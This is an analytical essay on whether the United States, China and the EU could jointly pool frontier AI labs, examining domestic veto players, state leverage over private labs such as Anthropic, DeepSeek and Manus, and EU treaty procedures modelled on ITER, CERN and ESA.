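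All three papers show what follows from their assumptions, not what governments do. There is some evidence from real negotiations. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors argue that the EU often did well in trade talks with the United States because its institutions limited what its negotiators could concede. But Washington and Brussels negotiate about trade all the time and know each other's procedures well, whereas Beijing has never seen an American government try to hand over a lab.

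### Who could block an American deal?

Congress could block an agreement to pool the labs in several ways. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after Bill Clinton signed it. Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but they would still need Congress to provide the money. Congress can also attach conditions to spending. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China without special clearance, and it could easily write a similar rule for AI.

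Even with every senator's support, a president would still need the agreement of the labs' boards and controlling shareholders, such as four of Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation.

Cloud suppliers have less leverage, but still some. A project that acquired Anthropic or OpenAI without the lab's supply contracts would get researchers and models but too few chips. Amazon, Google or Microsoft might refuse to extend those contracts to a project that included the Chinese government, or might ask a very high price.

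Staff can block a deal that everyone else has approved. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They were defending a popular boss and probably the value of their own shares, so this doesn't show that they would leave over a joint lab. Google's experience in 2018 is perhaps a closer parallel. Thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned, after which Google let the contract run out.

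### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic, a leading lab, let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

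On 27 February Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Washington did not force Anthropic to provide its technology, although Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The Constitution also lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it.

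The military found Claude hard to give up. In late March it was still using the model to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for criticising the government's views. Hegseth had also told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even outside their military work, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

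A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the meaning of the law, by training it to refuse certain tasks. They thought it didn't matter whether the company had a bad motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

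After nine months, the Pentagon could stop using Claude, as it always could, and could make its contractors stop using it in defence work, at least until a rehearing. It still couldn't use Claude on its own terms. This is evidence that Washington can't simply tell a lab what to do, but $200 million is a tiny sum for a company worth $1.1 trillion, and a government that badly wanted a joint lab could offer or threaten far more.

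The appeals ruling may also make such threats more effective. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that its decision would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. Amazon and Microsoft sell far more to the Pentagon than Anthropic does, so they might give in sooner. But threatening a company's contracts would not stop its researchers from leaving.

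### What have the labs accepted?

Washington has had more success holding models back, as when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to clear up confusion about its regulation of frontier models. Smaller labs were unhappy that the government was keeping its rules private. Beijing would also have trouble relying on the rules because they are private.

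The labs have also accepted some oversight voluntarily. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this one-page document, each company should take four steps:

1. It should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure that they don't hack other systems.

2. It should have an internal team check that these controls work.

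3. It should have an independent outsider check them too.

4. It should put an independent committee of its board in charge of the controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is not legally enforceable, and the government neither appoints the outside auditors nor sets a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore both comply while running very different checks.

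The accord shows that Washington can get competing labs to sign the same commitments when they have to give up little. The labs already tested their own models, and none gave up any votes or revenue. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So the accord does not cover two of the companies whose data centres a joint lab would probably need.

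Some lab leaders want to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", and Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Leaders like him could be domestic allies of the kind Putnam found behind the Bonn deal. A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors, so its leaders might welcome an international agreement that slowed every lab.

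But Amodei could support a limit on everyone's training runs and still refuse to put Anthropic into a joint lab. He would also face opposition in the White House. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety.

### When Japan's promise depended on private firms

Washington once held the Japanese government to a result that private companies had to produce. In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers complained that Japanese rivals were dumping memory chips abroad (selling them at unfairly low prices) and that Japanese electronics companies avoided foreign chips. In the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, the Japanese government promised to monitor costs and export prices to prevent dumping, and to encourage Japanese companies to buy more foreign chips.

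In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, roughly double their share at the time. It considered this possible and welcomed it, but wrote that the outcome would also depend on competition, foreign companies' sales efforts and Japanese buyers. American officials treated the 20% as a commitment, while Japanese officials denied guaranteeing anything.

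Tokyo could not deliver the 20% itself, because private companies bought the chips. Some of the largest buyers, including NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, were also large chipmakers, so they would have had to buy more from their competitors.

Washington waited only about seven months to retaliate. In March 1987 Ronald Reagan announced 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including some computers, televisions and power tools, and they took effect in April. He left out chips, which American manufacturers needed. By November he had lifted the tariffs that punished dumping, a little under half of the total. He kept the rest because foreign companies were still selling too little in Japan, and they stayed in force until the two governments made a new agreement in 1991.

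The foreign share did grow. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry pressed large companies to buy foreign chips, and they began working with foreign suppliers on new products. When the first agreement ended in 1991, the share was still only about 14%. The new agreement openly included the 20% figure, to be reached by the end of 1992, and the foreign share passed 20% in the last quarter of that year. Pressure was probably not the only cause, since Japanese manufacturers also needed more of the processors that American companies made best.

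Washington imposed tariffs even though Tokyo could plausibly say that its shortfall was involuntary. In a joint AI project, the American government would be the one making the promise. If a lab's founders or engineers refused to join, Beijing could retaliate against unrelated American exports, even if the White House had tried its best.

A joint lab might be easier to deliver because it would need the consent of far fewer companies than Japan's chip market did. But Japanese buyers could meet the target gradually, and their government had six years to press them. If Anthropic's founders voted no, Washington would have nothing to hand over while it tried to change their minds.

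## Could Beijing deliver labs it mostly does not own?

Beijing could probably transfer ownership of a Chinese lab to a joint project faster than Washington could for an American lab. Getting the Chinese lab's researchers to do their best work for the project would be much harder.

The Chinese state owns only about 5% of DeepSeek. But *Beyond Ownership*, a 2015 paper by the law professors Milhaupt and Zheng, argues that the state controls private companies more than its shareholdings suggest, and state-owned companies less.

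Researchers looked up the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies and found that 95 belonged, or had once belonged, to official bodies such as the People's Congresses. The same was true of eight of the ten at the top internet companies. This is a loose measure, since it includes local bodies and former members, and the bodies have little power. But it shows how close successful owners stay to the state.

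Even state-owned companies disobeyed the government. In March 2010 the agency that oversees the largest ones told 78 of them to leave the property business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had left, and many of the 78 had expanded. The agency also planned to merge about two dozen smaller state companies into one holding company. They resisted, and the holding company had acquired only one of them a year after it opened.

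Milhaupt and Zheng also describe a forced merger of a private company. In 2009 the state-owned Shandong Steel agreed to take 67% of Rizhao Steel under a provincial government plan, although Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, fought the plan. Du still appears in Milhaupt and Zheng's list of private owners, which uses a 2013 ranking, so the state may never have fully absorbed the company.

They argue that large companies serve the leadership's goals because it brings them cheap loans, subsidies and protection from competitors. On this view, Liang Wenfeng would want something in return for cooperating with a joint lab, even if he couldn't openly refuse.

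### What can each lever compel?

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires companies to support it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, it promotes the Party's policies and monitors the company's compliance with the law. It has no formal right to decide on a private company's merger, but it can tell officials what is happening inside a lab.

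A golden share is a small shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic unit and appointed one of its three directors. That gives the state information about the unit's business and some influence over what its news and video apps show. But one director in three can't order a transfer, and it is unclear whether the share's rights extend to the teams that train ByteDance's AI models.

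**Model registration.** Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering most kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore keep a lab's product off its home market. The rules exempt research that isn't offered to the public, so they give officials little say over what a lab trains.

**Technology-export licences.** The commerce ministry can refuse to let a company send listed technologies abroad. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Officials could presumably license a lab's transfer to a joint project, but a licence would not force the lab to take part. Policy is also moving towards tighter limits. In July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) limiting foreign access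 to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that by September some of their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. Beijing could let these people join a lab overseas, but an American partner might wonder how freely they could work if their families needed permission to visit.

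Chinese regulators often get their way through informal guidance, calling managers in for an "interview". In 2010 the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), interviewed the main cooking-oil producers three times. At one meeting it ordered them to freeze prices for four months, and they did, although the law gave it power over only a short list of prices. In 2026 the NDRC and other regulators told Moonshot and StepFun to reject American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. They also told ByteDance not to let its shareholders sell shares to Americans without clearance.

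**Approval of listings.** A company needs the consent of China's securities regulator to list in Shanghai, and since 2023 it has had to file with the regulator before listing abroad. If DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused to cooperate, officials could hold up the company's planned listing. That threat is weaker because DeepSeek has already raised so much money without listing.

Of these tools, informal guidance is the only one Beijing could use to tell a founder directly to join a project, though it could use the others to punish him for staying out.

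### Ant, Didi and Manus

The Chinese state has stopped or reversed some very large private deals. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, then a world record. Ma had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier, but the regulators also worried about how much Ant lent with other companies' money. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, with his share of the votes falling from more than 50% to about 6%. So the state can probably reduce a founder's control of his company without buying his shares, although in this case it took more than two years.

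The ride-hailing company Didi shows that informal guidance can fail. The internet regulator had reportedly urged it to postpone its New York listing, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the regulator opened a security review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan the next month.

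The most relevant case is Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Manus started in China, moved to Singapore and closed its Chinese services. Then:

1. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

2. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal.

3. In March officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources in Quartz (2026).

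4. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported.

5. By 12 August Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

6. On 1 September Manus became independent again under its founders, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. It has since raised $500 million, as Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, noted.

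The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a specific legal entity, apparently to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. Under Chinese law, decisions from this kind of security review are final, so the companies could not challenge the order in court. Anthropic, by contrast, challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one.

Beijing apparently didn't have to pay for the reversal either. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) lists the buyers as Tencent and two venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund.

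But Meta had owned Manus for more than seven months by then, and former Manus employees had kept working in its Singapore office while the founders were stuck in China. Manus said it had to delete some users' data from after the purchase, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, but the deletion could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned.

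#### Blocking a deal and running a lab

Officials could see at once that they had succeeded in these three cases, because Ant didn't list, Didi's app disappeared and Meta gave up Manus. In a joint lab they would have to get several hundred researchers to work hard for years on problems that may have no solution. A researcher could turn up every day but save the best ideas for a later employer. If progress was slow, officials could not easily tell whether the researchers were reluctant or the work was difficult.

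China has made scientists work well on a state project before, testing an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. But those scientists were arming their own country after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help. DeepSeek's staff would be sharing their best work with the United States, whose export controls have held them back, perhaps under American managers.

### Who inside China could get in the way?

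Political scientists call a system "fragmented authoritarianism" when its top leaders face no elections but authority below them is split among many agencies. The idea comes from Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects. A Chinese ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give orders to the other. A project that needs both moves forward only if they reach a deal or somebody above them steps in.

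Handing over DeepSeek would involve many agencies. The commerce ministry would have to license the technology, and the NDRC might review the foreign investment. Other officials would have to let the staff travel, and Hangzhou would lose its most famous company. Any of them could ask for concessions or delay the transfer.

Xi Jinping has moved many decisions from the ministries to Party commissions, including one for science and technology created in 2023, so the 1988 account probably overstates the problem today. He would also give a joint lab with the United States his personal attention, at least at first. But the same agencies as before would make the everyday decisions in later years, such as which engineer may travel or which data may leave the country.

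Founders can also resist Beijing. In May 2026 TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reported that a state chip fund would lead DeepSeek's funding round, and interpreted this as a sign that the lab was becoming a state-backed national champion. Liang then led the round himself. Beijing may not have cared enough to insist, so this doesn't prove that he could refuse an order. He might not want to refuse a joint lab. According to Jiang, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, and Goldstein and Salib's lab would at least offer him that kind of work.

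Shareholders outside China would have less power to stop a transfer, but they could make it expensive. If Beijing made Alibaba give up its AI unit for a low price, American investors could sue in New York, where Alibaba's shares trade, and perhaps try to claim the joint project's American assets.

Researchers who can't leave China can still change jobs there, and they have a growing number of employers to choose from. The phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo are now developing language models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Travel limits may also persuade ambitious engineers to go abroad before they become important enough to need permission.

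#### Chips that Beijing does not control

Even a lab that obeyed Beijing would still depend on the United States for advanced chips. After Washington restricted rented computing power in November, Zhipu reportedly delayed new models because it had less access to those chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American ones, compared with three to six months in September. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips would reduce this dependence if it works.

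This means Washington can lower the value of China's contribution to a joint project while the two governments are still arguing over that value.

### Do autocrats face limits in bargaining abroad?

An autocrat doesn't need a Senate vote, which suggests a larger win-set, but the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many autocracies can punish a leader who backs down from a threat. She compared how other countries responded to threats from different kinds of regime. Threats from single-party governments were about as credible as those from democracies, while threats from personal dictatorships were less so. Later researchers have questioned the data on threats, and it is debatable which group China belongs to now that Xi has removed the limit on his terms as president.

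Jessica Chen Weiss found in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the Chinese government sometimes allows nationalist protests to show foreigners that it can't easily compromise, and stops them when it wants room to compromise. It allowed demonstrations after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided. So nationalist opinion does constrain the government, but the government partly controls that constraint.

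China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization are a closer match for a joint lab, because they involved giving foreigners a share of protected industries. In April 1999 Prime Minister Zhu Rongji took a generous offer to Washington. Bill Clinton turned it down, and American officials published the terms, which angered ministries and state companies in China. Zhu had offered foreigners 51% of some telecommunications businesses, which would have given them control, but the deal the two governments reached that November allowed only 50%.

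Beijing would get little sympathy if opposition within China blocked a joint lab, because Americans who believe Xi can order any company to do anything would assume he had chosen to break the promise. A Chinese negotiator would also find it harder than an American one to win concessions by pointing to opposition at home.

### Has China already merged its labs?

Some people in the United States already treat China's labs as extensions of the Party. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead if American companies slowed down too much (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further, with Beijing nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and gathering the country's best researchers at one secure site.

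Other writers see much looser control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that there was no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project to build AI that could match people at most mental tasks. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", and *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition between Chinese AI companies. Qian thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

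The public evidence still favours the second group. No merger had taken place by mid-2026, new companies kept entering the market, and DeepSeek and Moonshot went on raising their own money. In October China set up a state-owned National Data Group, backed by state telecommunications and power companies, but its job is to pool and sell data, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. A secret project could also exist, though it would need many of the same scarce chips and researchers as these companies.

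Beijing has tightened its control over who may invest in the labs and where their staff may go, but has left them to compete with one another. If it promised Washington more than one lab, it would first have to make those competitors work together, which it struggled to do with two dozen small companies it already owned.

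## Who could sign for Europe?

The EU and its 27 member states would probably all have to sign a treaty that pooled AI labs, because it would involve powers that belong to each. Lawyers call this a mixed agreement. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, would sign for itself. Europe would then need 28 signatures, or 29 with Britain's, while the United States and China would need one each.

### Which powers would the treaty touch?

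The EU can act only where its members have given it the power to. The consolidated Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2020) lists most of these powers, and a joint AI lab would involve several of them.

Research is the area where the EU could most easily sign. It can run its own research programmes, and member states stay free to run theirs. The EU could therefore pay into a joint lab and offer it the EU's share of time on public supercomputers. But it couldn't use its research powers to stop France from funding a rival lab, so it couldn't deliver the kind of ban that Hausenloy and colleagues want for MAGIC.

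The EU has much less power over industry. It can support, coordinate or add to what its member states do, but the treaty article on industry rules out harmonising their laws. *Legal Foundations for a New EU Industrial Policy* (2024) describes this as a "weak competence". It would not let the EU order Mistral to join a pooled project.

Only the EU, not its member states, can make trade agreements, which cover goods, services, foreign direct investment and the commercial side of intellectual property. So France could not offer China easier access to the French market in return for a seat on the lab's board.

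Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A joint frontier lab would need rules on espionage, staff vetting and military use of its models, and the EU could not accept all of those rules on behalf of its 27 members.

The member states also decide who may own what. Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2008 text) leaves their systems of property ownership alone. Vesala's *Property and European Integration* traces the rule to the Schuman Declaration of 1950 and the coal and steel treaty of 1951. That treaty put France's nationalised coal mines and Germany's mostly private ones under one authority without changing their owners.

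So the EU could not nationalise Mistral, and Article 345 would not stop France from doing so. France would still have to follow other EU rules. For example, if it paid Mistral's shareholders far more than their shares were worth, the Commission could investigate the payment as state aid.

### How does the EU conclude a treaty?

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the procedure. For a joint lab it would go roughly like this:

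1. The European Commission recommends opening talks. If the treaty is mainly about foreign and security policy, the EU's High Representative does so instead.

2. The Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, authorises the talks and names a negotiator. It can give the negotiator instructions and appoint a committee to follow the talks.

3. The Council authorises the signature. It can also let the agreement apply provisionally before it enters into force.

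4. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent. It would have this right because the lab would need a permanent institution and probably a good deal of EU money.

5. The Council concludes the treaty.

The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which usually means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It must decide unanimously if the treaty covers a field where EU law requires unanimity, such as foreign and security policy. The Council could therefore approve a civilian research agreement over the objections of a few governments, but military clauses might give each government a veto.

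Any member state can also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the treaty is lawful. If the Court finds that it isn't, the treaty can't enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its own treaties.

#### Why the member states would sign too

The best guide to the division of powers between the EU and its member states is the Court of Justice's Opinion 2/15, on the EU's trade agreement with Singapore. The EU and Singapore initialled the text in September 2013. In May 2017 the Court ruled that the EU could not conclude it without the member states (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017, press release).

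The EU had exclusive power over nearly everything in the agreement, including market access, public procurement, intellectual property, competition and direct investment. The two exceptions were portfolio investment, in which the investor doesn't try to influence how the company is run, and a system that let investors bring claims against governments outside the national courts. The Court said this system could not exist without the member states' consent. Because of these exceptions, the agreement would need approval from national and regional parliaments as well as the European one, according to IISD's *ECJ rules that European Union–Singapore FTA requires ratification by EU member states* (2017).

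Both subjects could easily come up in a joint AI project, because the labs have private owners. If Mistral's investors exchanged their shares for small stakes in the project, they would become portfolio investors. They would also want protection against the governments running it, and might well ask for arbitration outside the courts of France or China. Governments that already owned their labs would have much less need to cover either subject in a treaty.

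The Court clarified later in 2017 that when the EU and the states share a power, the Council can choose to let the EU use it alone. The Council seems unlikely to do so here. In the Singapore case, every member state that submitted written observations argued against letting the EU sign alone. Even if the Council were willing, the national security clauses would prevent it, because the EU could not accept obligations that belong to the states.

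### Wallonia and the Canada trade deal

In October 2016 Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, with about 3.6 million people, held up CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, after seven years of work. Belgium's federal government needed the consent of its regions to sign, and on 14 October Wallonia's parliament refused. Its members objected to the agreement's special court for investors and worried about farmers.

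The EU and Canada had to postpone a summit planned for 27 October. That day, Belgium's politicians agreed on a declaration that met some of Wallonia's demands, including a promise to ask the Court of Justice about the investor court. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October, so Wallonia delayed the signature by only three days.

Ratification has taken much longer. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but by 2025 about ten member states had not ratified it. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020 and the French Senate in 2024. Neither vote ended the agreement, because neither government formally told the EU that it would not ratify.

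The Netherlands has also held up an EU agreement. In April 2016, 61% of voters in a Dutch referendum rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine. The Dutch government ratified it in 2017, after the other EU leaders gave written assurances.

A joint lab would face the same risk many times over. Suppose each member state had a 98% chance of ratifying within two years, and the decisions were independent. The chance that all 27 would do so is:

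0.98²⁷ ≈ 58%

Real decisions influence one another, and 98% is a guess. But even very cooperative governments could miss the deadline together.

Provisional application would help less than it did with Canada. Both sides could bring back their tariffs if CETA fell apart, but if a joint lab gave Europe a copy of its best model and a regional parliament then voted no, nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. The United States and China would therefore probably want to wait for the last ratification.

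The EU could also split the treaty. After the Court's ruling, it separated the investment clauses from the rest of the Singapore agreement and concluded the trade part, which took effect in November 2019, without national ratification. A separate research treaty could put EU money and computing time into a joint lab quite quickly, but it wouldn't bring in Mistral or settle the security rules.

### Who represents Europe in other joint projects?

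The closest existing model is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia are each members individually. France and Germany are represented by Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is a member itself and shares the EU's institutions.

| Model | Who votes | Who pays | Who owns the assets |
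|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Euratom has one seat; some votes are weighted by contribution | Euratom pays Europe's share, with help from France and others | The ITER Organization, once it has the equipment |
| CERN (particle physics) | Each member state has one vote | States, according to national income | CERN |
| European Space Agency (ESA) | Each state has one vote, but none on optional programmes it doesn't join | States; they choose which optional programmes to fund | ESA, on behalf of the states taking part |
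| EuroHPC | The Commission has half the votes; participating states share the rest | The EU, states and some companies | EuroHPC or others, depending on the machine |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The EU acts for its members among the parties | No joint project to fund | No shared assets |

#### ITER and its European agency

The ITER agreement avoided 27 ratifications because Euratom has its own treaty and procedure. According to the *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the Council approved the agreement and the European Commission concluded it. The EU has no equivalent treaty for AI.

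Europe covers 45% of ITER's construction costs, according to the European Commission, while the other members, including China, cover about 9% each. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), votes reflect contributions when the members can't reach consensus. But appointing the director-general, setting the total budget and admitting new members all require unanimity, so China has the same veto over those decisions as Europe.

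Weighting votes by contribution suited Europe in fusion, where it pays the most. In an AI project it would favour the United States, which has most of the computing power, so Europe and China would both want more decisions to require unanimity.

Each ITER member delivers its share, much of it as equipment, through a domestic agency. Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007), its members are Euratom, the member states and associated countries such as Switzerland. In the original plan Euratom was to supply €7.65 billion of the agency's €9.65 billion, or 79%. It received 5 of the 70 votes on the governing board, or 7%. France, Germany, Italy and Britain had five votes each, and smaller states had one to three. (The EU has since amended these rules, and Britain has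 left.)

This lets Europe speak to outsiders with one voice while its 27 governments argue among themselves. The agency also owns what it creates or buys, unless it agrees otherwise with the Commission. A similar agency for AI could promise a joint lab a fixed amount of computing time and then buy it from whichever European data centres had spare capacity. It could not provide Mistral that way, because it could not buy a company's researchers from a supplier as it would computing time.

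#### CERN, ESA and EuroHPC

CERN's members are states, and Germany's vote counts the same as Bulgaria's although Germany pays far more. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A lab that wanted to keep frontier models from third countries could copy CERN's voting rules but not its publication rule.

ESA lets governments choose which optional programmes to join, which would suit a Europe where only some states wanted a joint lab. It also places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. That rule might suit a lab less well, since the best engineers may not be in the countries that pay.

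EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a body the EU can create under its treaty rules on research. The Council sets one up on a proposal from the Commission, after consulting the Parliament. The common rules for nine other joint undertakings allow states, private members and international organisations to join alongside the EU (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)87*, 2021). A joint undertaking could therefore admit AI companies as members. At EuroHPC, however, private members advise, and only the Commission and governments vote.

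#### The AI convention

In September 2024 the Commission signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on behalf of the whole EU, and the United States and Britain signed the same day. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU.

The EU could sign the Council of Europe's AI convention without its member states because its AI Act had already set common rules on most of the subject, which gave it exclusive power to make the agreement. The convention also exempts national security. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but doesn't require them to hand over a lab. A pooling treaty would need fewer European signatures the more closely it resembled this convention.

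### Mistral, a gigafactory, ASML and Britain

Suppose the United States and China invite Europe into a joint lab. France wants to bring in Mistral, and Germany wants to offer a gigafactory on its territory. The Netherlands wants to keep control over ASML's exports of chipmaking machines, and Britain wants its own seat.

| Promise | Who signs the treaty | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| EU research money and supercomputer time | The EU | The European Parliament |
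| Mistral joins the lab | France | Mistral's founders and other shareholders, unless France forces them |
| The gigafactory provides machine time | The EU and Germany | The consortium that owns the chips |
| ASML may sell machines to the lab or its members | The Netherlands, plus the EU if trade rules change | ASML, and in practice Washington |
| Britain provides Isambard-AI, its public supercomputer | Britain | Parliament, which has 21 sitting days to object |

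France's signature would not transfer any Mistral shares. The founders and investors would have to sign a separate sale agreement. The largest outside investor is ASML, so a French promise would depend partly on a Dutch company that was already the subject of a different promise.

Germany could commit its own money and any machine time it had bought. The consortium would have to sell the rest by contract. The Commission and Germany might both have to approve the lab's access, too.

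The Netherlands would have the most leverage. EU law sets common rules for exporting goods with military uses, but national officials decide on the licences. The Dutch government could sign the treaty with a declaration that nothing in it obliged the Netherlands to grant ASML an export licence. If the others rejected the declaration, the Dutch could decline to ratify the treaty, which would also hold up Mistral and the gigafactory.

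Britain could ratify much faster, because it needs the approval of only one parliament. But it might prefer Switzerland's route. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor Euratom, but it rejoined Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026, according to ITER. Fusion for Energy's *Welcome back Switzerland in F4E* describes this as full membership, with a part in the agency's governance. On the same terms, Britain would get a vote inside Europe's delegation but no seat of its own. In 2023 it turned down an offer to rejoin the fusion programme, so it may not want such an arrangement.

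### One seat or several?

A single EU seat would stop Washington and Beijing from playing European governments off against each other. It would also give the project one partner to hold responsible if Europe failed to pay. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, made a related case in its 2024 essay *CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table*, calling for a European lab to give the EU more influence over AI.

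Large states rarely give up their own seats in international bodies. In 2015 the Commission proposed that the euro countries share one seat at the International Monetary Fund by 2025, but their governments never adopted the plan. A Commission official holding a single European seat in an AI pool would also have to ask the French government about Mistral and the Dutch government about ASML before promising anything.

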